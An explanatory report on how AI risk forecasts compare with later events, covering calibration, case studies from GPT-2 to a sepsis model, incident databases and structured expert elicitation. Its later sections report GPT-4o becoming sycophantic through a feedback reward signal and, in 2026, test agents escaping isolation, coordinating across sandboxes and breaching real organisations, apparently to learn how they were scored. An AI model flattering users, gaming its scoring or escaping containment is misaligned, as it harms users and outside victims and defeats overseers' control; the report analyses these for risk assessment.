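# Perceived and realised risk in deployed AI systems, and how expert teams can calibrate their risk judgement

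## What perceived risk, realised risk and calibration mean

Risk assessment of an AI system means estimating, before people use it, what harm it could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies do this before releasing chatbots, coding tools or driving software, and hospitals and public agencies do it before adopting such products. The estimates help teams decide whether to release a product, with which safeguards and to how many people. What happens after release often differs from the estimates. Teams that overestimate the danger withhold useful products or restrict them too much, while teams that underestimate it expose people to preventable harm. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated team gives each of a set of events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

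In an invented example, a pharmacy chain is about to add a chatbot to its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. The release team lists twenty things that could go wrong, including the chatbot stating a wrong dose and a customer ending up in hospital as a result. The team estimates a 10% chance of at least one such event in the first year, assuming three million conversations and a filter that passes questions about doses to a human pharmacist. The managers find that risk tolerable and launch the chatbot. A year later, no customer has gone to hospital because of a wrong dose. The managers want to know whether the estimate was right, but they can't determine this from that outcome alone.

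### The basic terms

A *hazard* is something about a system or its use that could lead to harm, such as the chatbot's tendency to misstate doses. *Harm* is the damage itself. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts harm into four classes: injury to health, including psychological injury; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights and of legal protections for labour and intellectual property; and damage to property, communities or the environment. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to such harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the chatbot gives ten times the right dose and a pharmacist notices the error when the customer repeats it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards because no harm has occurred. This report treats them separately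 because a team can count near misses and learn from the count, whereas a hazard can stay on a list for years without anything happening.

*Severity* is how bad the harm is, and it needs a scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The "substantial" level covered 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million; examples of the top level were more than a million deaths and losses above $100 billion. Such scales equate harms that are hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues concede that a political catastrophe on the top level might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A severity scale is therefore partly a convention, and a team has to settle it before launch to make comparisons afterwards.

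*Risk* combines probability and severity. The European Union's AI Act defines it this way (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024, *AI-Related Risk*), as do most technical definitions. Teams do better to record probability and severity separately, because keeping only their product loses a good deal of information. For example, a 10% chance of one hospital stay and a one-in-100,000 chance of ten thousand hospital stays both come to an expected 0.1 stays, but a year without incident is weak evidence about the first probability and almost none about the second.

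A probability also means little without the *exposure*, the amount of use over which harm could occur. (Zanotti and colleagues, following research on natural disasters, use the same word for the people and things that a hazard could harm.) Suppose that every three million conversations carry a 10% chance of at least one hospital case. If customers hold thirty million conversations in the first year, the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the chatbot is no worse than before. A forecast of "10% in the first year" that doesn't mention the assumed three million conversations would then look too low, even if the team had judged the system correctly.

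A sensible starting point for an estimate like the 10% is the *base rate*, the frequency of the event in comparable cases. If four of forty earlier health chatbots put someone in hospital within a year, the base rate is 10%. Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement, and using telephone advice lines staffed by pharmacists instead might give quite a different figure.

### Perceived risk and realised risk

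In this report, *perceived risk* means the probability and severity of harm that an expert team states or assumes before a system is in use. A team that launches without having thought of a hazard has in effect assumed that its probability is negligible. The study by Saeri and colleagues provides a large-scale example of perceived risk. Their panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over the five years from late 2025, if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not how often such panels turn out to be right. Saeri and colleagues describe the values as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

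In psychology, "perceived risk" has another meaning. In his review *Perception of risk* (1987), Paul Slovic traced lay people's ratings of hazards largely to dread and unfamiliarity. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied this tradition to AI in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios drawn from a set of 71, and rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100. Perceived risk averaged 34.7 among the public and 19.3 among the experts. Members of the public who saw more risk also tended strongly to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, against −0.30 among the experts), so their ratings seem to reflect a general attitude to AI more than separate estimates. General attitudes are also a poor guide to views on a particular hazard. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain,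 Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 56% of experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, yet similar shares (70% and 66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. A team's estimate of 10% is useful because later events can count against it. Ratings like these can't be tested that way, though they matter for public acceptance and policy.

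*Realised risk* is the rate and severity of harm that a team observes in operation, with the safeguards then in place. To compare it with a forecast, the team has to express both in the same unit. Three hospital cases in three million conversations is a rate of one per million. The forecast of a 10% chance of at least one case in three million conversations implies a rate of roughly one per 28 million.

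### Why one outcome settles so little

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a customer had gone to hospital in the first year, the team's 10% forecast could still have been correct, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The year without a case is not a good test of the forecast either. Suppose one member of the team had put the chance at 40%. A year without a case had a probability of 90% on the team's forecast and 60% on the dissenter's, so the result favours the team's forecast by 1.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. A case would have favoured the dissenter's forecast by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from proof.

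A set of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. Suppose the team gave 10% to each of its twenty hazards, and the hazards are independent, so one incident does not change the chance of another. Two incidents are the most likely result, and the chance of four or fewer is about 96%. A year with no incidents would be unremarkable, at 12%. Eight incidents would be strong evidence against the forecasts, because the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 2,400. If the dissenter had put every hazard at 40%, eight incidents would be about 500 times as likely under the dissenter's forecasts as under the team's, while two would be about 90 times as likely under the team's.

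This arithmetic assumes that the hazards are independent, and they may not be. Several of the pharmacy's hazards may depend on the same filter, so that if it breaks, they all occur together. In the extreme case, if all twenty depended on one filter with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the average would still be two incidents a year, but about nine years in ten would have none and the other would have twenty. When one broken filter causes eight incidents, they are closer to one piece of evidence against the team's estimates than to eight, and a team that counts them as eight will overcorrect.

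### Calibration and discrimination

Two incidents out of twenty fit the team's forecasts but do not show that each hazard had a 10% chance of causing one. Two of the hazards might have been near-certain to cause an incident and the other eighteen harmless. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell such hazards apart by giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have either this skill or calibration without the other.

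Imagine that the chain keeps records over several launches, until it has 100 hazards, of which ten led to incidents. The team's statistician knew the base rate and gave every hazard 10%. Her calibration is perfect, but her discrimination is nil, so her forecasts don't help the managers decide where to put a safeguard. The team's senior pharmacist, who knew the medicines, gave 50% to each of the ten hazards that later led to incidents and 30% to each of the other ninety. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is poor, because all the hazards he put at 50% led to incidents and none of those he put at 30% did. His forecasts add up to 32 incidents, when only ten occurred. If the managers refuse to accept any hazard above 25%, they will reject all 100 hazards if they use the pharmacist's forecasts and accept all 100 if they use the statistician's.

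The pharmacist's fault is easier to correct. If it is stable, the team can check how often the events he rated at 50% or 30% actually happened, and adjust his next forecasts to match. No adjustment can produce a ranking from the statistician's hundred identical forecasts, so the statistician has to learn something about medicines. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade probability forecasts once the outcomes are known, reward both calibration and ranking.

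### Four ways in which estimate and event can differ

The simplest mismatch is an estimate that is *too high*. The team gives each of many hazards a 10% chance of leading to an incident, and almost none of them does. Pharmacists spend their days on harmless questions that the filter has sent them, and customers give up waiting. When an estimate is *too low*, more hazards lead to incidents than the team expected, and people come to harm. Both are errors in the size of the estimate, which a team can correct once it has seen enough cases.

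Sometimes a team anticipates the *right hazard in the wrong form*. The pharmacy team worried about dosing and tested whether the chatbot ever stated a wrong dose. In use, a parent asks about a medicine without mentioning that it is for a small child, and the chatbot gives the correct dose for an adult. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre for free-expression research at Columbia University, describes a real example. Developers built guardrails to stop chatbots from producing disallowed content, but some users held very long conversations, which weakened the models' safety training. Revising a probability does little good in such cases, because the safeguard is designed for the wrong form of the hazard.

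The last possibility is a *hazard not listed*. For example, lonely customers might start using the pharmacy's chatbot for company at night, some of them in distress. Lists that go through a system part by part often miss such hazards, because much harm comes from parts in combination. The Knight Institute's essay illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina. The response concentrated on the levees, with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

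Catalogues of known risks help somewhat. The 24 categories that Saeri and colleagues put to their panel come from a review of 74 frameworks, which together document 1,725 risks. But a team that had listed a category as broad as "overreliance" could claim afterwards to have foreseen the night-time customers, though nobody would have designed a safeguard for them based on that word. Whether an event counts as unlisted or as another form of a listed hazard therefore depends on how loosely the team worded its list.

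### What a low figure can mean

Realised risk is measured with the safeguards on, so a low figure has more than one explanation. Suppose the pharmacy's filter sent 50,000 questions about doses to human pharmacists during the quiet year. Without the filter, the chatbot might have answered them all safely, which would mean the danger was small from the start, or it might have answered a hundred dangerously, which would mean the filter prevented serious harm. The chain's records show no hospital cases either way, and they would also show none if customers had been harmed but nobody had told the chain.

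The forecast is ambiguous in the same way unless the team says which safeguards it assumes. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates under two conditions. With no additional safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With what the study calls "pragmatic mitigations", they gave only five risks more than a 10% chance. If such mitigations are put in place and few catastrophes follow, that outcome will test only the second set of estimates. Similarly, the pharmacy chain's quiet year is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe enough to keep running with its filter, but no evidence that the chain could safely switch the filter off.

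## Where expectations at launch and later events have differed

Real launches are harder to judge than the pharmacy chain's. Developers usually name the harms they fear without giving probabilities, and afterwards they often publish only an impression of the misuse they happened to notice. Outsiders can therefore tell whether a developer overestimated or underestimated a risk more easily than they can tell by how much.

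### GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written disinformation

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses of such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing. Because of these concerns, OpenAI held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI gave no probability for any of the four misuses and no date by which to expect them.

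OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, it released a 345-million-parameter version to the public while selected partners studied the larger ones. In August, with a 774-million-parameter version in use, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use led it to reconsider.

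OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. Less reassuringly, a team at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and produced models that could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. People could clearly misuse the model, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing so. It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

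The lack of visible misuse has more than one possible explanation, as with the pharmacy's filter. Until November the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so withholding the full model, the main safeguard, may have prevented some misuse. But other groups had meanwhile published language models, some of them larger than GPT-2 by OpenAI's account. The Decoder, a technology news site, also mentions such alternatives in its retrospective. Anyone determined to generate fake articles could have used one of these models, so withholding GPT-2 can explain only part of the lack of misuse, at least towards the end.

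After November, OpenAI could no longer monitor how the model was used, because people run a downloaded model on their own machines. The fullest assessment of the following years is in *Import AI 375* by Jack Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and co-wrote the announcement. He concludes that everything on the list did happen, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and so far with milder effects than the team had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use of language models has probably been producing low-grade content to earn money online, which was not on the list. The team also misjudged who would be responsible for misuse, because it asked what an organisation as skilled and well funded as OpenAI might do with the model, whereas misuse spread once chatbots became simple enough for anyone to use.

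Clark gives no counts, and he uses the episode to argue for restraint in regulating AI, which gives him a reason to stress the exaggeration. Still, he is criticising his own forecast, and his account fits what OpenAI reported at the time. The forecast identified the hazards well, with one large omission, but it misjudged their timing and scale and overestimated the risk from GPT-2 itself.

OpenAI now describes the GPT-2 release in similar terms, but its explanation is contested. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it believed that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any cognitive task as well as a person, would arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise on weaker systems as if they were dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research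 at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as denying that any of the caution rested on expecting a jump. He said OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which the company now recommends as "iterative deployment". He also feared that the new account put the burden of proof on those urging caution, so that a developer would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

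The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account of the history. In the announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as the reason for holding the model back and added that other groups could soon reproduce it, but did not mention a sudden jump. Clark recalls that capability jumped as the team enlarged the model from 120 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and that the team already pictured the successors it could build by enlarging it further. That suggests a series of stronger systems more than a single leap. The company's later version is right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in 2019, and it completed the staged release partly to give developers of more powerful models a test case.

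The harmless outcome doesn't show whether the caution was excessive. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, a year without it would have been the likely result, and a nine-month delay might still have been justified. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew in 2019 what a model like this would do in public, and that a gradual release is a way to find out while the developer can still stop. But researchers had to wait for the full model, and Clark suspects that the delay backfired by provoking other groups to build and publish copies.

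### GPT-3 and the misuse that OpenAI found

OpenAI could see far more of what users did with its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020, customers used it through an API, a connection to a model running on the company's own servers, so OpenAI could review their plans and limit their usage. It still worried most about political influence operations, in which organised groups spread misleading content to sway opinion. It designed its usage rules and detection around the risks that research had predicted, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model for writing computer code.

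OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for purposes well beyond disinformation. These purposes included spam advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had anticipated other kinds but expected them to be less common. For political content, it came to think that short posts boosting misleading material might matter more than the long fake articles it had first tried to prevent.

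OpenAI published no figures for each kind of misuse, so outsiders cannot check the proportions, and its detection methods could have distorted them in either direction. It was looking hardest for political content, which should have made that easier to find than medical spam. But professional influence campaigns have more reason to hide than medical spammers, and more skill at it. OpenAI's review of customers' plans may also have deterred some campaigns. It is therefore safer to conclude that the first list was too narrow than that influence operations were rare.

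OpenAI also misjudged how widely people would use GPT-3. At first it regarded the model as an internal research artefact, and it filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The worry about political disinformation returned in 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. By then, AI tools could also produce deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. In January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, which draws on a survey of about 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, in large part because of AI-generated content.

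Counts of AI-generated misinformation after the 2024 elections were modest. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed cases that WIRED magazine had collected around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms during major elections that year.

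In 2025, however, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers, reported that generative AI was used in about 80% of the competitive national elections of 2024. That is compatible with the smaller counts, since a single campaign video is enough for a country to be counted. But WIRED's collection includes only what its contributors noticed, and fact-checkers see little of what people send each other privately.

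None of these sources measures how many votes changed, and a ranking of risks doesn't imply any particular number of changed votes. Evidence from 2024 gives little support to the fear that deepfakes would decide elections. The milder expectation, that campaigns would use generative AI almost everywhere and sometimes to deceive, was right. Whether experts overestimated deepfakes depends on which of the two they had in mind, and many of their statements were too vague to tell.

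### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Risk estimates can also be too low. This error is often harder to notice because the system keeps working, but less well than its buyers believe. For example, Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record and alerts staff when the score is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before any large independent test appeared.

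A common measure for a sepsis prediction model is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC measures discrimination, not calibration. Epic's own documents gave values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later reported an AUC of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

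Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the alert level that Wong and colleagues examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alarm in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. A hospital can lower the alert level to miss fewer patients, but this causes more false alarms and doesn't improve how well the model ranks patients by risk. A weak ranking, like the statistician's identical forecasts in the pharmacy example, can't be improved without new information about the patients.

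Everyone involved knew that such a model could miss patients, but the expected rate was wrong. The study covered only one medical centre and measured the model's predictions, not its effect on patients. Doctors also detect sepsis without the model, so it remains unknown how many patients fared worse because staff relied on it. But the case for adopting the model had rested on an accuracy figure that independent testing elsewhere did not confirm.

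### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the model became very sycophantic. It flattered users and, more seriously, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's description, which lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company saw risks of harm to users' mental health and of emotional over-reliance. It withdrew the update three days after releasing it, FXStreet (2025) reported, and published two post-mortems within a week.

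In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second account, it explained how the update had led to sycophancy. During training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, so this signal also rewarded flattery. The changes also weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to OpenAI as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

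OpenAI wrote in the second post-mortem that the release had generally looked good in offline evaluations, the automatic tests it runs before launch. The A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one, also looked good, because the users who had the new version seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. A few expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some of them worried more about its tone and style, and none of them flagged sycophancy by name.

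ISPR's *Perils of presence* records that OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease. OpenAI went with the test results, and later said this was the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automatic tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions.

An A/B test that measures whether users like a model can't detect sycophancy, because users would probably like a model that had become sycophantic, at least for a few days, just as they would like one that had improved. The favourable result was therefore nearly as likely in either case, and it should hardly have changed anybody's estimate of this hazard. The evaluations didn't cover sycophancy, so the testers' unease was about the only relevant evidence that OpenAI had.

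It doesn't follow that testers should always prevail. A tester who doubts every model will eventually be right, so the weight their unease deserves depends on how often they sensed something wrong with earlier models that later gave no trouble. The post-mortem covers only one release, which OpenAI examined because it went badly. OpenAI drew the more cautious lesson that it should test behavioural problems as it would any other safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). With a dedicated test for sycophancy, the testers would not have needed to name the problem themselves.

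The team had thus identified the hazard but, in effect, launched as though its probability were negligible. The severity of the outcome is harder to judge, because the post-mortems describe what the model did and which dangers OpenAI saw in it but do not count the people harmed. ChatGPT had so many users that even a very low rate of harm per conversation would have affected some people over the three days.

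### Harm before launch: the breaches of 2026

In the cases described so far, harm could begin only once users had access. But in 2026, several AI systems caused damage while their developers were still testing them, in environments the developers believed were sealed off.

The largest case concerned Hugging Face, a site on which developers share AI models. The company disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, and no malicious customer had asked for the attack. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000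 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest test took place in April. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI reported that an agent in training had again got past the barriers around it. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models.

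Developers had anticipated the hazard, since they tried to isolate the tests. They misjudged the chance that the isolation would fail, and may not have estimated it at all. Someone who assumes that a test environment is sealed treats that chance as zero, and so concludes that no capability of the model, however dangerous, can cause harm outside it. If the isolation then fails, the abilities that can cause harm outside are the model's most dangerous ones, because the test is meant to bring those out.

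The breaches also show that the usual way of counting exposure omits testing before release. A forecast for a product's first year starts on the day of release. If a developer runs a thousand agents for several days beforehand, with safeguards reduced to measure what they can do, those runs should also count as exposure when calculating the rate of breaches. Few breaches are known so far, and nobody has published how many such tests took place without one, so the rate per test is unknown. There may also be breaches that have not been disclosed, since in the largest known case the victim was the first to make the attack public.

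### Developers' and researchers' worries against recorded incidents

A few well-known cases are weak evidence of how experts' worries compare with events in general, because people remember the surprising ones. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) attempted a broader comparison using three large collections.

Rao and colleagues took the developers' view of risk from all 461,181 model cards that Hugging Face held in July 2024. A model card is the description that a developer publishes with a model, and it may include a section on risks. Only 64,116 cards had a risk section, and in about 85% of these the section had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Rao and colleagues took the researchers' view from the MIT Risk Repository, which then listed 967 risks from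 43 published frameworks. They took actual events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, with 869 incidents up to January 2025.

They used a language model to extract the risks from the cards and to sort both the risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. On a sample of 50 developer risks, the model agreed with human coders 84% of the time. The shares in each category were as follows.

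| Category | Developers (model cards) | Researchers (MIT repository) | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

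(The two categories without a figure for researchers make up about 40% of their risks between them, by subtraction.)

Developers write mostly about biased or offensive output and technical failure, which account for 81% of their mentions and 51% of the incidents, so their main concerns are justified. They neglect malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of all incidents. In one of these, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A model card may describe the corresponding risk only as "outputs realistic faces", a phrase Rao and colleagues quote from the card of a video-generation model. Like "overreliance" in the pharmacy example, the phrase is too broad to design a safeguard from. Rao and colleagues suspect that experts neglect such harms because these harms depend on how people choose to use a model,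 which is hard to predict from the model itself.

They also accuse researchers of neglect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Malicious use makes up 17% of the researchers' list and 22% of the incidents, a modest difference. The gap is wider for misinformation, which makes up 6% of the list and 13% of the incidents.

The developers' figures also need some caution, because Rao and colleagues counted every mention, including copies, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of a few well-known ones, and their developers tend to copy the original model card. One paragraph on bias pasted by thousands of people can therefore outweigh hundreds of separately written judgements. The 44% measures how often a worry appears in the cards, which may be quite different from how many developers hold it.

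The collections also cover different systems. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the incident database ranges from deepfakes to a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A developer whose model sorts customer emails has no reason to mention video fraud, so part of the gap in malicious use may reflect which models have cards.

A second study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), used a different method and also found that malicious use was a common cause of incidents. Li and colleagues classified 499 incidents involving generative AI by hand. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the person whose voice a fraudster had cloned. A developer who thinks only about the user will overlook these people. The agreement between the two studies is weaker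 evidence than it appears, because Li and colleagues took many of their cases from the same incident database. Where a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst plausible outcome, so some of the "realised" harm in such data is also an expert's estimate. In one such case, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they treated this as a wrong decision.

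### Whether experts worry about the wrong things

Researchers write a great deal about inequality, environmental damage and loss of human agency, while the incidents in the table are about fraud and bias. This difference doesn't show that researchers forecast badly, because the share of attention they give a risk isn't a prediction of how often it will cause incidents. A researcher may devote a fifth of a paper to economic harm because she thinks it is rare but grave, slow to arrive, or poorly understood.

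Severity matters most here because the shares give every incident the same weight. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people, while another causes forty frauds a year and no deaths. After five years, the database will contain about 200 frauds and, with 95% probability, no entries for the first hazard. A team that ranked hazards by number of entries would ignore the first one until it occurred, even though its expected toll is 100 deaths a year.

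Incident databases also leave out slow harms because, as Li and colleagues point out, they record single events. The gradual loss of a skill or the decline in illustrators' income has no date on which a journalist could report it. Rao and colleagues therefore describe the researchers' interest in such harms as forward-looking. News coverage adds its own biases. The databases also have no entries for harms that developers prevented, so a fear that developers acted on can look exaggerated.

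The breaches of 2026 provide a small test of the inference. In the January 2025 data, the subcategory for AI systems that pursue their own goals accounted for less than 1% of recorded harms and less than 1% of developers' mentions. Judged by how closely those shares matched, the developers had assessed the risk perfectly. Eighteen months later, hundreds of agents attacked a real company to find out how a test was scoring them. It is debatable whether they were pursuing their own goals, but a team that had dropped the hazard because the database contained so few cases would have been badly prepared.

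This defence has a limit, because it could otherwise excuse any worry. A period without harm counts more heavily against a worry if the harm was expected soon or often. Someone who gives a harm a 50% chance each year and then sees five years without it is far more likely to have been wrong than unlucky, since five such years in a row had only a 3% chance on that estimate. The panel that Saeri and colleagues questioned put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years. If that risk is spread evenly, the panel's estimate implies about a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first year, so a first year without one is almost no evidence against the estimate.

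## Stating a risk forecast that can be checked later

OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 gave neither probabilities nor dates, so people can still argue about how much the company overestimated the risk. A team can avoid this by wording each forecast so that a stranger with access to the records could decide a year later whether the event had happened. The wording needs more care than the probability.

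### From a worry to a forecast

Suppose a company is about to release a tool that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording, and it writes in its planning document, "The model could be misused for fraud." No later event could contradict this, because it means only that misuse is possible. "There is a serious risk of fraud" is hardly better, since one reader may take "serious" to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance.

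The team first has to specify the event it fears. "Fraud" could mean a fake call from a relative in trouble, a fake voice that gets past a bank's telephone check, or an advertisement in the voice of a celebrity who never agreed to it. The team decides to forecast cases in which a caller uses speech made with the tool to impersonate someone the listener knows, and obtains money. It gives the other two kinds of fraud their own entries, because different safeguards would prevent them.

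Without a *severity threshold*, a $20 scam would count as much as the loss of somebody's savings. The team sets the threshold at $10,000 lost by one victim, which is where a financial loss goes from negligible to minor on the scale Saeri and colleagues used. The team counts failed attempts separately, as near misses.

The *exposure* is the five million recordings the team expects customers to make, and the *period* is the calendar year 2027. Victims often report fraud late, so the entry also needs a closing date. The loss must occur in 2027, and the company must confirm it by 31 March 2028.

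The entry then lists the safeguards that the forecast assumes. Customers must read out a random sentence to prove that the voice is theirs, and the tool adds an inaudible watermark to every recording. If the company drops the voice check in July, the team scores the forecast only on recordings made up to that day, so that the effect of changing the product isn't mistaken for an error in the estimate.

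Finally, the team names the *source* it will use to settle the question. Victims, banks and the police can report cases to the company, and an employee outside the release team checks the audio for the watermark. But many phone calls are not recorded, so the company will confirm only some of the frauds. The team therefore forecasts confirmed cases. It separately records in the register its guess that it will confirm one case in ten, so that nobody later mistakes five confirmed cases for five victims.

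### Asking the team for a number

People have to supply the number, and how the company asks them affects their answers. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person might say "about ten" and the others would adjust their answers towards it. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, is designed to prevent this. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps in detail.

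The company asks five employees to forecast the number of confirmed frauds in 2027. Each researches the question separately and may consult anyone except the other four. Each then gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and a percentage from 50 to 100 for how sure they are that the true number lies between the lowest and highest. The best guess comes after the range because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Asking for "plausible" numbers discourages useless answers such as "between zero and a million".

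People choose different levels of confidence, so the organiser converts all the ranges to the same level, often 80%. If *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest number, *U* the highest and *C* the stated confidence, the new range runs from *B* − (*B* − *L*) × 80/*C* to *B* + (*U* − *B*) × 80/*C*. An employee who gave a lowest number of 2, a highest of 12 and a best guess of 5, and was 60% sure, would get a range from 1 to about 14. The conversion is crude, but it makes the answers comparable, and employees can correct their range later if it misrepresents their view. Earlier experiments found that people were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves, which is the reason for not asking everyone for an 80% range from the start, although that would be simpler.

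The organiser then shows everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the number very high or very low. The group receives background data only at this stage, because people anchor on any figure they see before answering. Suppose the best guesses were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. The employee who said 13 used to work in a bank's fraud department and explains how criminals splice old recordings together to pass voice checks. An engineer replies that the tool locks an account after three failed attempts. Everyone then answers again in private, and the best guesses are now 3, 3, 4, 5 and 10.

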